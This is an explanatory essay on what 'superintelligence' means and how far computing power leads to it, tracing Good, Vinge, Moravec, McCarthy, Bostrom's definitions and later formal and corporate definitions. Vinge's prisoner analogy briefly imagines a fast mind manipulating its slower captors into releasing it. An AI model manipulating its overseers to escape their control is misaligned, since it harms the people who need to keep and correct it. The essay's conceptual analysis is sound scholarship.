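# Superintelligence: what the word means, and how far computing power alone leads to it

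## Where the idea came from, and the terms needed to discuss it

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. People have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone could build one, and since 1976 about whether a fast enough computer would be most of what is needed. Hans Moravec, then a young roboticist, thought artificial intelligence was failing mainly because it lacked computing power, while his advisor John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought it lacked ideas.

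### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good drafted *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1963 and published it in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

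The step to better machines follows almost from the definition, but an explosion also requires that the improvements not slow down. If each generation is harder to design than the one before, they could come more and more slowly even though each designer is cleverer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen and did not discuss this possibility. He came closest to it when answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. This was a guess about how much intelligence a given amount of extra machinery would add, and he offered no evidence for it. Much of the later argument depends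 on whether it is right.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his description of the machine has held up better than his timing. He expected a very large artificial neural network (many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength) that would handle ordinary language with ease and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does.

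He also expected the machine to do an enormous number of things at once. Computers would soon reach a billion pulses per second, which might make them a million times faster than the brain's signalling. But the human cortex has about five billion neurons working in parallel, each with thousands of connections, so one very fast processor taking a single step at a time would probably not keep up. He allowed that this might be wrong, because neurons are unreliable and the brain must therefore do much of its work in duplicate. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations. He estimated that, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for simulating a whole brain. Moravec could have found support in these estimates, and McCarthy in his view that designers would first need to understand more about the brain, or about thought, or both.

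### Vinge: faster minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known later form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing ways of predicting the future stop working because minds greater than human ones are driving events. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also reported a friend's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claim for the previous thirty years.

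Vinge's more lasting contribution is his distinction between "weak" and "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman mind is human in kind but much faster. He imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Strong superhumanity would be more than a faster human-equivalent mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say exactly what. As an illustration, he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever give an enormously speeded-up dog's mind one human insight. At a millionfold speed-up, those years would pass in about nine hours, presumably without producing one. Vinge thought the outcome might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind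 before speeding it up.

The example appeals to intuition and proves nothing, but it separates speed from quality, a distinction that the phrase "more computing power" tends to blur. Speed multiplies the abilities a mind already has but does not obviously add new ones. However, a fast human mind, unlike a fast dog's, could use its extra centuries to work out how to rewire itself, so for minds like ours speed might eventually lead to quality.

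Vinge saw four ways to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks, together with their users, might do so; people and computers might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. He noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, since in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He wrote that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

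He was more cautious about machines alone than his dates suggest. He thought it was probably foolish to expect a machine to match the mind before hardware matched the brain. He expected success only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain, because writing the software would involve many false starts.

### Hardware, software and algorithms

Hardware is the physical machine, and software is the instructions it carries out. An algorithm is the method behind those instructions, and it stays the same in any programming language.

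The obvious algorithm for adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion adds them one at a time, which takes about a billion operations. A better one uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes three: an addition, a multiplication and a division. On a computer that does a million operations per second, the first takes about seventeen minutes and the second takes three millionths of a second. Getting the same gain from hardware alone would require a machine about 300 million times faster.

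Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less computing. McCarthy's side of the dispute draws on the possibility of such shortcuts, but nobody can promise one for any given problem. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, complained that AI researchers were spending their effort on methods that needed less computing "even where there is no evidence that they exist".

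### Counting operations

The basic unit of computing speed is operations per second, or ops. A single operation is very small. Moravec's examples in *Rise of the Robots* are adding two ten-digit numbers and storing the result at a particular place in memory. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, and in rough comparisons with brains an instruction counts as one operation. The computers available to robotics researchers in the 1970s and 1980s ran at about 1 MIPS.

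Writers on the subject switch between these units without warning, so one conversion is worth doing in full. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, put the computing needed to emulate a human brain at almost 100 million MIPS:

100 million MIPS = 10^8 × 10^6 instructions per second = 10^14 operations per second.

That is a hundred trillion. For comparison, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) puts the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 at 1.5 trillion operations per second, which is 1.5 million MIPS.

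More recent work uses FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which counts only arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. This differs slightly from counting instructions, because moving a number around in memory is an instruction but not a FLOP, and one instruction on a modern chip can trigger many arithmetic operations. A chip can also do more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, corrects for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Its figures are still peaks from the manufacturers' specification sheets, and real work usually runs slower because chips have to wait for data from memory and from other chips. A claim that one machine is twice as fast as another is therefore open to some doubt, but these details hardly matter when the gap is a factor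 of a million.

### Training a model and running it

Discussing today's AI systems requires a distinction that Good and Vinge did not need, between training a model and running it. A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from what the trainers want, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the finished model, which engineers call "inference", means using the parameters, which no longer change, to compute an answer to a new question.

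Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while the requirement for running a model is a speed, measured in FLOP/s. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^22 FLOP in total. A machine ten times slower would take about three years to produce the same model.

Confusing operations per second with total operations leads to bad comparisons with the brain. Moravec's 10^14 is a speed. It bears on whether a computer could run a humanlike mind in real time, but it doesn't directly measure how much computing it would take to produce one. A brain working at that speed for twenty years would perform about 6 × 10^22 operations. That total is closer to a training figure, although it leaves out whatever the brain inherits from evolution.

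The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given score on a range of tests has been falling by a factor of five to ten each year. The paper also warned that much of the progress in top scores has come from using more expensive models, so a record score may not mean more ability per dollar.

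### Moore's law, twice

Most forecasts of machine intelligence rely on Moore's law, and the name covers two different claims.

Moore's law originally concerned how many components fit economically on a chip. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one until manufacturing defects start to raise it again, so at any time there is a number of components that minimizes the cost of each. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at about 50, said it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years (Computer History Museum, *1965* timeline entry).

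The other claim is about how much computing a dollar buys. Bostrom argued in 1998 that this was the version worth keeping, because engineers might find ways other than shrinking components to increase computing power. It is also the version that matters for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, in calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. It notes that better software adds further gains.

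The rate has varied. According to Moravec, the computing power available at a given price doubled every two years before the 1980s, every eighteen months during the 1980s, and about every year in the 1990s. For AI chips since 2023, Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year, which means doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, after which computing power at a given price roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

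Small differences in doubling time add up. In 1976 Moravec estimated that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million, which is twenty doublings. Closing that gap takes twenty years if computing power doubles every year, thirty if it doubles every eighteen months, and forty if it doubles every two years. Buyers can also close it sooner by spending more, as they have done lately. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, so higher spending accounts for much more of the recent rise in training compute than cheaper chips do.

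None of this amounts to Good's explosion. Exponential growth can be slow, as it is in a savings account at 1% interest, an example from a blog post by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. According to the same post, computing power has grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades without fundamentally changing human existence.

### Four views and three questions

Moravec puts computing power first, and expects that researchers with machines about as powerful as a brain will find the methods largely by experiment. McCarthy puts ideas first, writing in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough, and that current ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the power. Others would copy the brain, using neuroscience to find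 the design that programmers lack. Some would improve or link human minds, which are already intelligent.

People can hold more than one of these views, and Good held parts of several. They part on three questions.

One question is how much computing a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, a few participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while a few others suspected they might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Most agreed with Moravec, who expected computers to match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years.

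Another question is whether more computing power leads to the missing methods. Moravec expected faster machines to let researchers try schemes that had been impractical and learn from the results. If McCarthy was right, researchers could have all the speed they wanted and still lack the idea they needed.

The last of these limits progress beyond human level. Good supposed that doubling the spending on a machine of ordinary intellect would make it ultraintelligent. Vinge gave the example of a dog that has a thousand years to think and still reaches no human insight.

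## Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence

Vinge found it hard to describe the stronger kind of mind, beyond saying that it would be more than a fast human. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three abilities that it must have: social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science.

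### The 1998 definition, clause by clause

Bostrom compares the machine with the best human brains, so outdoing the average expert is not enough. The best physicist and the best diplomat are different people, and the natural reading, though Bostrom doesn't state it, is that the machine has to beat each of them at their own work. That is a much harder test than beating any one person at everything. He doesn't give a unit for measuring "much smarter".

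"Practically every field" requires general ability but allows a few exceptions. Without that allowance, a machine that beat people at everything except one odd skill would not qualify. Bostrom does not say how many exceptions a machine may have, though the three abilities he names can hardly be among them. Naming them was sensible, because computers in 1998 already beat people at arithmetic and chess, and they could have gone on to many more such successes without producing any new science or gaining any social skills. General wisdom is the hardest of the three to test for, and Bostrom later treated it very differently.

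Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and what it is made of. It could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or cultured brain tissue.

Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community. He argued that, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The second reason is better because anyone can check it. The first depends on what an intellect is, which the paper doesn't explain, though it apparently counts a network of computers as one but not a network of people.

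### Weak superintelligence

The same paper describes a lesser case, in which programmers reach human-level AI and then stop improving the software, while engineers keep doubling the speed of the hardware every eighteen months. The first doubling makes the AI think twice as fast. After a few more, it becomes what Bostrom calls a weak superintelligence, which is much the same as Vinge's weakly superhuman mind. Ten doublings would take fifteen years and make it about a thousand times faster. Computing power could add this speed without any new ideas beyond those needed for human-level AI.

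In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom applied the term "superintelligence" to uploads. An upload is a working copy of a particular person's brain. Engineers would make it by mapping the brain in three dimensions and emulating it on a computer. The upload would start out functionally identical to the original brain, but a fast computer could run it at a much higher speed, which would make it weakly superintelligent. Engineers might then improve its architecture to make it a strong superintelligence, functionally superior to the original brain as well as faster.

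Weak superintelligence fits the paper's definition badly. An upload of an ordinary person would have that person's wisdom and social skills. It could do far more work in a day, but it is not obvious that speed would make it much wiser or more socially skilled than the best human brains. Bostrom addressed this sixteen years later by making speed a separate form of superintelligence.

### The wording of 2014

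Bostrom (2009) gave a third definition, published between the other two, in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge. He described a general intelligence far ahead of the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gave the tentative definition that most people now quote, in which the intellect has to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

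This definition omits the three named abilities and the word "best". Read literally, it sets a lower standard without "best", since a machine could greatly exceed typical human performance and still do worse than experts. Bostrom probably didn't intend this, because a few lines later he describes an "engineering superintelligence" as one that vastly outperforms the best current human minds in engineering. He still takes no position on what a superintelligence consists of or whether it has experiences, although he grants that experience might matter a great deal for some moral questions.

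Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz doesn't meet this definition. However well it plays, it is smart only within chess, and a superintelligence must excel in virtually all domains. Such a program can still be a superintelligence within its domain, and could be important, but Bostrom says he will state the restriction whenever he uses the word in this narrower sense.

### Speed, with numbers

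The book then divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom roughly defines "much" here as multiple orders of magnitude, or several factors of ten, so a mind that runs three times faster than ours would not qualify.

Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological brain. In one hour it would do 10,000 hours of thinking, or nearly fourteen months' worth. It would finish a ten-hour book in 3.6 seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it about four and a half years of thinking without sleep, so Bostrom's claim that it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon is about right. At a million times the speed of a biological brain, it would do 8 million hours of thinking in an eight-hour working day. That is a little over 900 years, which he rounds up to a millennium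 of intellectual work.

To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, the outside world would seem almost to stop. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a teacup dropped by a friend sink towards the carpet over "several hours". This is a slight exaggeration, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter. The cup would have to fall nearly six metres for the drop to feel like three hours.

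Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like eighteen and a half hours to a mind running a million times faster than ours. The same trip by jet would feel about that long to us, because light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to run on computers in the same building.

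Such a mind could not easily speed up physical processes. It might prefer to work with digital objects, or to handle matter through tiny manipulators, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post from an online reading group on the book, noted that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to wait years to see what a drug does to patients, at least at first. To a mind running a million times faster than a human's, a five-year trial would seem to last five million years. If a ten-year project includes one year of waiting that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. Speed therefore helps most with work that is almost all thinking, such as mathematics and programming.

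### Collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Firms, academic communities and countries are already collective intelligences. They do best on problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. More members, better members or better organisation would make them more intelligent, but Bostrom says that even a 50% increase in the world's population would not produce a collective superintelligence.

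Bostrom's imaginary planet MegaEarth would qualify as a collective superintelligence. It has our technology for communication and coordination, but a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, then MegaEarth's seven thousand trillion inhabitants include 700,000 such scientists alive at once.

PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, objected that genius does not scale this way. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. By his own unpublished count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, because the number of researchers can grow but the attention available for their results is limited. Others replied that early scientists had made the easier discoveries, and that people remember Newton's time and place because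 they produced a Newton. The thread did not settle the matter, but either explanation is a reason to doubt that a million times the people would produce a million times the science. The definition also depends on performance, which a headcount doesn't measure.

The definition also does not require wisdom, which Bostrom describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines a very large, very well coordinated organisation of knowledge workers that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects threats to its own survival and collapses after a short burst of growth. If it were capable enough, it would count as a collective superintelligence, though it would not have met the 1998 definition, which included general wisdom. Dropping wisdom changes the definition more than any of the rewording does, because something very capable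 can now qualify without good judgement about what matters.

Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to make precise. Bostrom defines it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". He says its intelligence would exceed ours by at least as much as ours exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He thinks some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have more raw computational power in their brains than we do. If so, our advantage over them comes from how our brains are organised, and computing power alone does not explain the largest difference in intelligence we can observe. The comparison is loose, because a bigger brain does not necessarily do more useful computing.

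Large societies don't seem to explain the difference either, because many distinctly human abilities are highly developed in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. These bands do inherit their language and techniques from a great many earlier people, which weakens the example.

Bostrom's other illustration is congenital amusia. People with this condition cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, yet they perform normally in most other respects. They evidently lack some special circuitry that ordinary listeners have. By extension, there may be talents that no human has, and a mind with no more computing power than a human brain could gain enormously from having them.

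### Whether one form could build the others

Bostrom claims that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so he calls their "indirect reach" equal. Human indirect reach is also equal if we can eventually build any form of superintelligence, though we would take longer.

The three forms differ in "direct reach", which is what a mind can do as it stands. Speed helps with long tasks whose steps must be done in order, and having many people helps when the work can be divided or needs many kinds of skill. Quality would be the most capable form, "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are for all practical purposes beyond the other two. Bostrom clearly doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equivalent of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

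These two claims are compatible only if a merely fast mind can design a mind of higher quality, even though some other problems are beyond it. Bostrom gives no separate argument that it can. The assumption is plausible for a fast human, since humans already study brains and design learning machines, while Vinge's fast dog would never start such work. But it is close to what McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about, which was whether enough computing power would lead to the missing ideas.

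### The advantages of digital minds

Bostrom supports the possibility of all this with a list of ways in which machines could outdo brains. These are his hardware figures, from 2014:

| | Human brain | Digital hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one element | about 200 cycles per second at peak | about 2 billion cycles per second |
| Speed of internal signals | 120 metres per second or less | 300 million metres per second, using light |
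| Number of elements | somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons | can grow to fill a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | four or five items | much larger |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | about a hundred times that in a cheap smartphone |
| Endurance | tires in hours, decays over decades | neither |

The first row gives a factor of ten million. At 200 cycles per second, a neuron can fire at most a hundred times in half a second, so anything the brain does in that time can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing many things at once. The speeds in the second row limit size. If a signal has to cross a brain and return within ten milliseconds, it can travel 60 centimetres each way. A sphere that wide has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. If signals travelled at the speed of light, a system that met the same time limit could be as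 large as a dwarf planet.

The factor of ten million does not measure how much faster a digital mind would be, because a single fast processor has to do the work of billions of neurons, as Good pointed out in the 1960s. A processor that handled one nerve signal per cycle would handle 2 billion a second. A hundred billion neurons firing at their peak rate would send 20 trillion a second, ten thousand times as many, though they never all fire at that rate together. The number of chips needed to match a brain depends on how much computing a brain really does.

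The memory advantage may also be smaller than it looks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* suggested that working memory is small because the brain compares the items in it with one another. If it compares every pair, going from five items to nine raises the number of comparisons from about 25 to 81. If it tries every possible order, the number of orders rises from 120 to 362,880. A machine that thought this way would also need much more computation for each extra item, however much storage it had.

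Software may matter more. According to the summary of the book in *Superintelligence 5*, people could edit a digital mind easily and without damaging it, and copy it as often as they liked. The copies could have the same goals, and in some kinds of AI they could share memories. Digital minds could also have specialised modules, as powerful as our visual system, for subjects that we have to work through by slow general reasoning. Bostrom had already stressed copying in 1998. Once one AI has mastered a field, later ones can load its program or its trained connection strengths and start at the same level, whereas human experts can't transfer their skills this way.

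Bostrom wrote in 2009 that better architectures and learning algorithms are harder to predict than faster processing and "may be even more important" than advantages in processing power and memory. His view is closer to McCarthy's than to Moravec's, at least about intelligence beyond human level.

### Are organisations in or out?

Bostrom's 2014 definition sets a higher threshold than his 1998 one, but it allows a large enough crowd of people to be a superintelligence, whereas in 1998 he excluded companies as "not intellects". Both definitions exclude existing organisations. The 2014 definition does so because a collective superintelligence has to outstrip every current cognitive system by a wide margin, and today's companies and scientific communities are among those systems. MegaEarth meets the 2014 definition but would fail the 1998 one, both because it is a society and because nobody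 could hold a conversation with it.

Bostrom did not make the rest of the book fully consistent with this. Its general definition still requires an "intellect", and he says that a collective would have to become much more integrated before it formed a single unified one. MegaEarth, as he describes it, has not become that integrated.

There is some evidence that groups have an intelligence of their own. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews studies of group performance, including a 2010 experiment by Woolley and colleagues that had groups solve visual puzzles, brainstorm, negotiate and play checkers. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their success had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence. Psychologists treat the same kind of correlation between tasks as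 evidence of general intelligence in individuals. The finding weakens the unqualified claim that groups are not intellects, although a small group in a laboratory is very different from a company.

The other reason from 1998 is more convincing. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a thief taking chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain. The company responds no faster and no more cleverly than the employee who is there. It applied whatever intelligence it has months or years earlier, when it hired staff and set procedures.

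A participant in the same discussion found the 2014 threshold strange. If something special should happen when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, the participant argued, something similar should happen when an organisation reaches it, yet the threshold for organisations depends on how capable they already are. Bostrom accepts that the threshold is relative. He sets it at the level of the early twenty-first century and notes that humanity might already be close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the world had at most a thousandth of its present population. Another participant replied that Bostrom's real interest is in something separate from humanity that could outperform all of it. That seems the best explanation of why existing organisations are part of the comparison.

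### Telling quality from speed

There is a simple argument that quality is only a matter of speed. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including one that ran a quality superintelligence. So a fast enough human mind could eventually produce every answer the superintelligence could.

This is much less impressive once we work out how long it would take. Suppose the better mind needs no more than 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure for a brain. A human mind running a million times faster than normal, and doing one operation by hand per second of its own time, would do a million operations per second of real time. It would need 10^8 seconds, about three years, to reproduce one second of the better mind's thinking, and it might not understand any of the result. The argument doesn't refute Bostrom's claim, which is only that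 some problems are beyond speed "for all practical purposes".

The distinction between speed and collective superintelligence is weaker. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a comparable speed superintelligence could do nearly anything a collective can, and at least as well, because it doesn't need to divide the work or pass messages between members. A person thinking ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a bit faster than one. Groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but a single fast system could in principle switch between approaches too. On this view, a collective is a way to get more speed or better quality, and hardly a third form of superintelligence.

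### How vague the terms are

Bostrom knows that his terms are loose. He says roughly what "much" means for speed and leaves readers to interpret the remaining vagueness sensibly. For quality he gives no number, only the comparison with animals, and it is unclear what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean.

"Domains of interest" raises a different problem, because somebody has to decide which domains count. Bostrom's discussion of animals indicates that he means complex mental tasks that matter to humans, since a zebrafish's mind is very well suited to a zebrafish's needs. But the count still depends on how finely one divides the tasks. A machine that was far better than anyone at mathematics, programming and science, but no better than average at dealing with people, would fail the 1998 definition, which lists social skills. It might pass the 2014 definition if someone split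 mathematics into fifty branches and treated social skill as one exception among a hundred domains.

"Virtually" is also needed because people already perform perfectly in some domains. In the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) points out that no machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses. He therefore requires a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or, where doing better is impossible, optimal. This is tidier than Bostrom's wording, and stricter, because it applies to every cognitive domain and so excludes a machine that is weak in a few of them.

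The choice of reading matters mostly for machines near the line, and so for predicting when superintelligence will arrive, because a machine that is better than everyone at almost everything would qualify on any reading. In 2008 Bostrom gave less than a 50% chance that anyone would develop superintelligence by 2033. On his homepage, in text he wrote after publishing his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he describes its birth as "presumably not very far off", without giving a new definition there.

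## Rival definitions, and the objection that the concept is confused

Yudkowsky tried to fix the wording of Bostrom's definition, and other writers wrote new ones. By late 2026, companies, campaigners and members of the US Congress also had their own. These definitions differ on whom the machine has to outperform, at what, and by how much.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most exact rival doesn't mention people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula gives every agent a single score, Υ:

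Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a chess opponent. It answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could generate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
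- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments have a low K.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

The weights can determine which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there were only two environments, one with a 10-bit program and one with a 20-bit program. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and roughly 1/1,000,000. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score about 0.00088. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score about 0.00049, so it would rank as less intelligent.

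Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K for an environment, you have to rule out every shorter program that might generate it. That means running them all, and some never stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the score "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a longer calculation eventually gets closer to the true value, but nobody can say how close it has come. They estimated the score by running agents on a random sample of programs. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

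Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. If several hypotheses fit the data equally well, nothing in the data shows that the simplest is true.

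A more practical problem with using the formula to define superintelligence is that it has no threshold. One could call a machine superintelligent if it scored far above any person, but nobody knows a person's score. Human social life would also take an extremely long program to generate, so the formula would give it almost no weight. A machine could therefore score very high without the social skills that Bostrom required in 1998.

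### Chalmers and the mouse

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) still measured machines against people. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something prevents it.

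After hearing Chalmers give this argument as a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a post for IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers had "consistently refused" to say what the three terms meant. The published paper does define them, but the definitions are hard to apply. The distance from a mouse to Einstein is no easier to measure than the distance from a chimpanzee to a human, the comparison Bostrom used for quality.

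Chalmers avoided this problem by supposing that there is some capacity, G, and that a system with more G is proportionately better at making systems with still more of it. Skill at designing AI might be an example. If other abilities that people care about increase with G, the argument works without any measure of intelligence as a whole. It then depends on whether such a capacity exists, and experiments could at least provide evidence about that.

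### Levels of AGI and its successors

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human ability in all areas. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, a table that classifies AI by performance and breadth. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. The performance levels run from 0, no AI, to 5, a machine that "outperforms 100% of humans".

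The table has separate columns for narrow and general systems, so a chess program like Deep Fritz, Bostrom's example, does not count as a superintelligence. At level 5, the narrow column lists the chess program Stockfish; AlphaZero, which plays several board games; and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Level 5 in the general column is "Artificial Superintelligence", marked "not yet achieved".

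This level is easier to reach than Bostrom's superintelligence in one respect, because a machine slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify, whereas Bostrom's definition requires it to be greatly better. The comparison is also with individual people. A later paper from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that the field lacks empirical grounding and proposes to measure progress by testing separate cognitive abilities.

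Other definitions set a higher standard by comparing the system with groups of people rather than individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires artificial superintelligence (ASI) to have superhuman ability in virtually all domains of human interest, and expects it to outperform large groups of experts. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) requires a system to outperform "collective human expertise". The minimum it describes, which combines all three of Bostrom's forms, is a large number of AIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at a hundred times human speed and coordinate very well.

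*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to put a number on the margin. Its top level requires a machine to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks tested, and it measures the lead in each family like this:

m = (machine's average score − experts' average score) / standard error of the difference

It suggests 2 as the passing mark. The standard error is the spread of the differences between tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose the machine leads by an average of one point out of a hundred, and the spread is five points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and m is exactly 2, so the machine passes. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.05, and a lead of a tenth of a point is enough. The formula measures how sure the testers can be that the machine is ahead, so a machine can pass without being ahead by much. The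 scale also requires accelerating self-improvement, which most other definitions leave out.

The least demanding formal definition comes from game theory. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a general AI as superhuman if it outperforms a representative rational player in at least one game, no such player outperforms it in any other, and experts never judge its play to be worse than average. Yudkowsky's example of noughts and crosses is not a problem for this definition, since a draw is not a defeat. But a machine that beat people at one card game and tied with them at everything else would also count as superhuman.

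### What companies and campaigners mean

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, according to Asia Times. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A paragraph of context describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person individually or all people working together, and a machine could outperform the first without outperforming the second.

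Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describes AGI as a machine that matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that (*Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, 2025). The "humanist" superintelligence he wants to build is more modest. It works on particular problems in the service of people, within limits, and tends to specialise in a field such as medicine. A system that excelled only at medicine would not meet Bostrom's 2014 definition, for the same reason that Deep Fritz doesn't.

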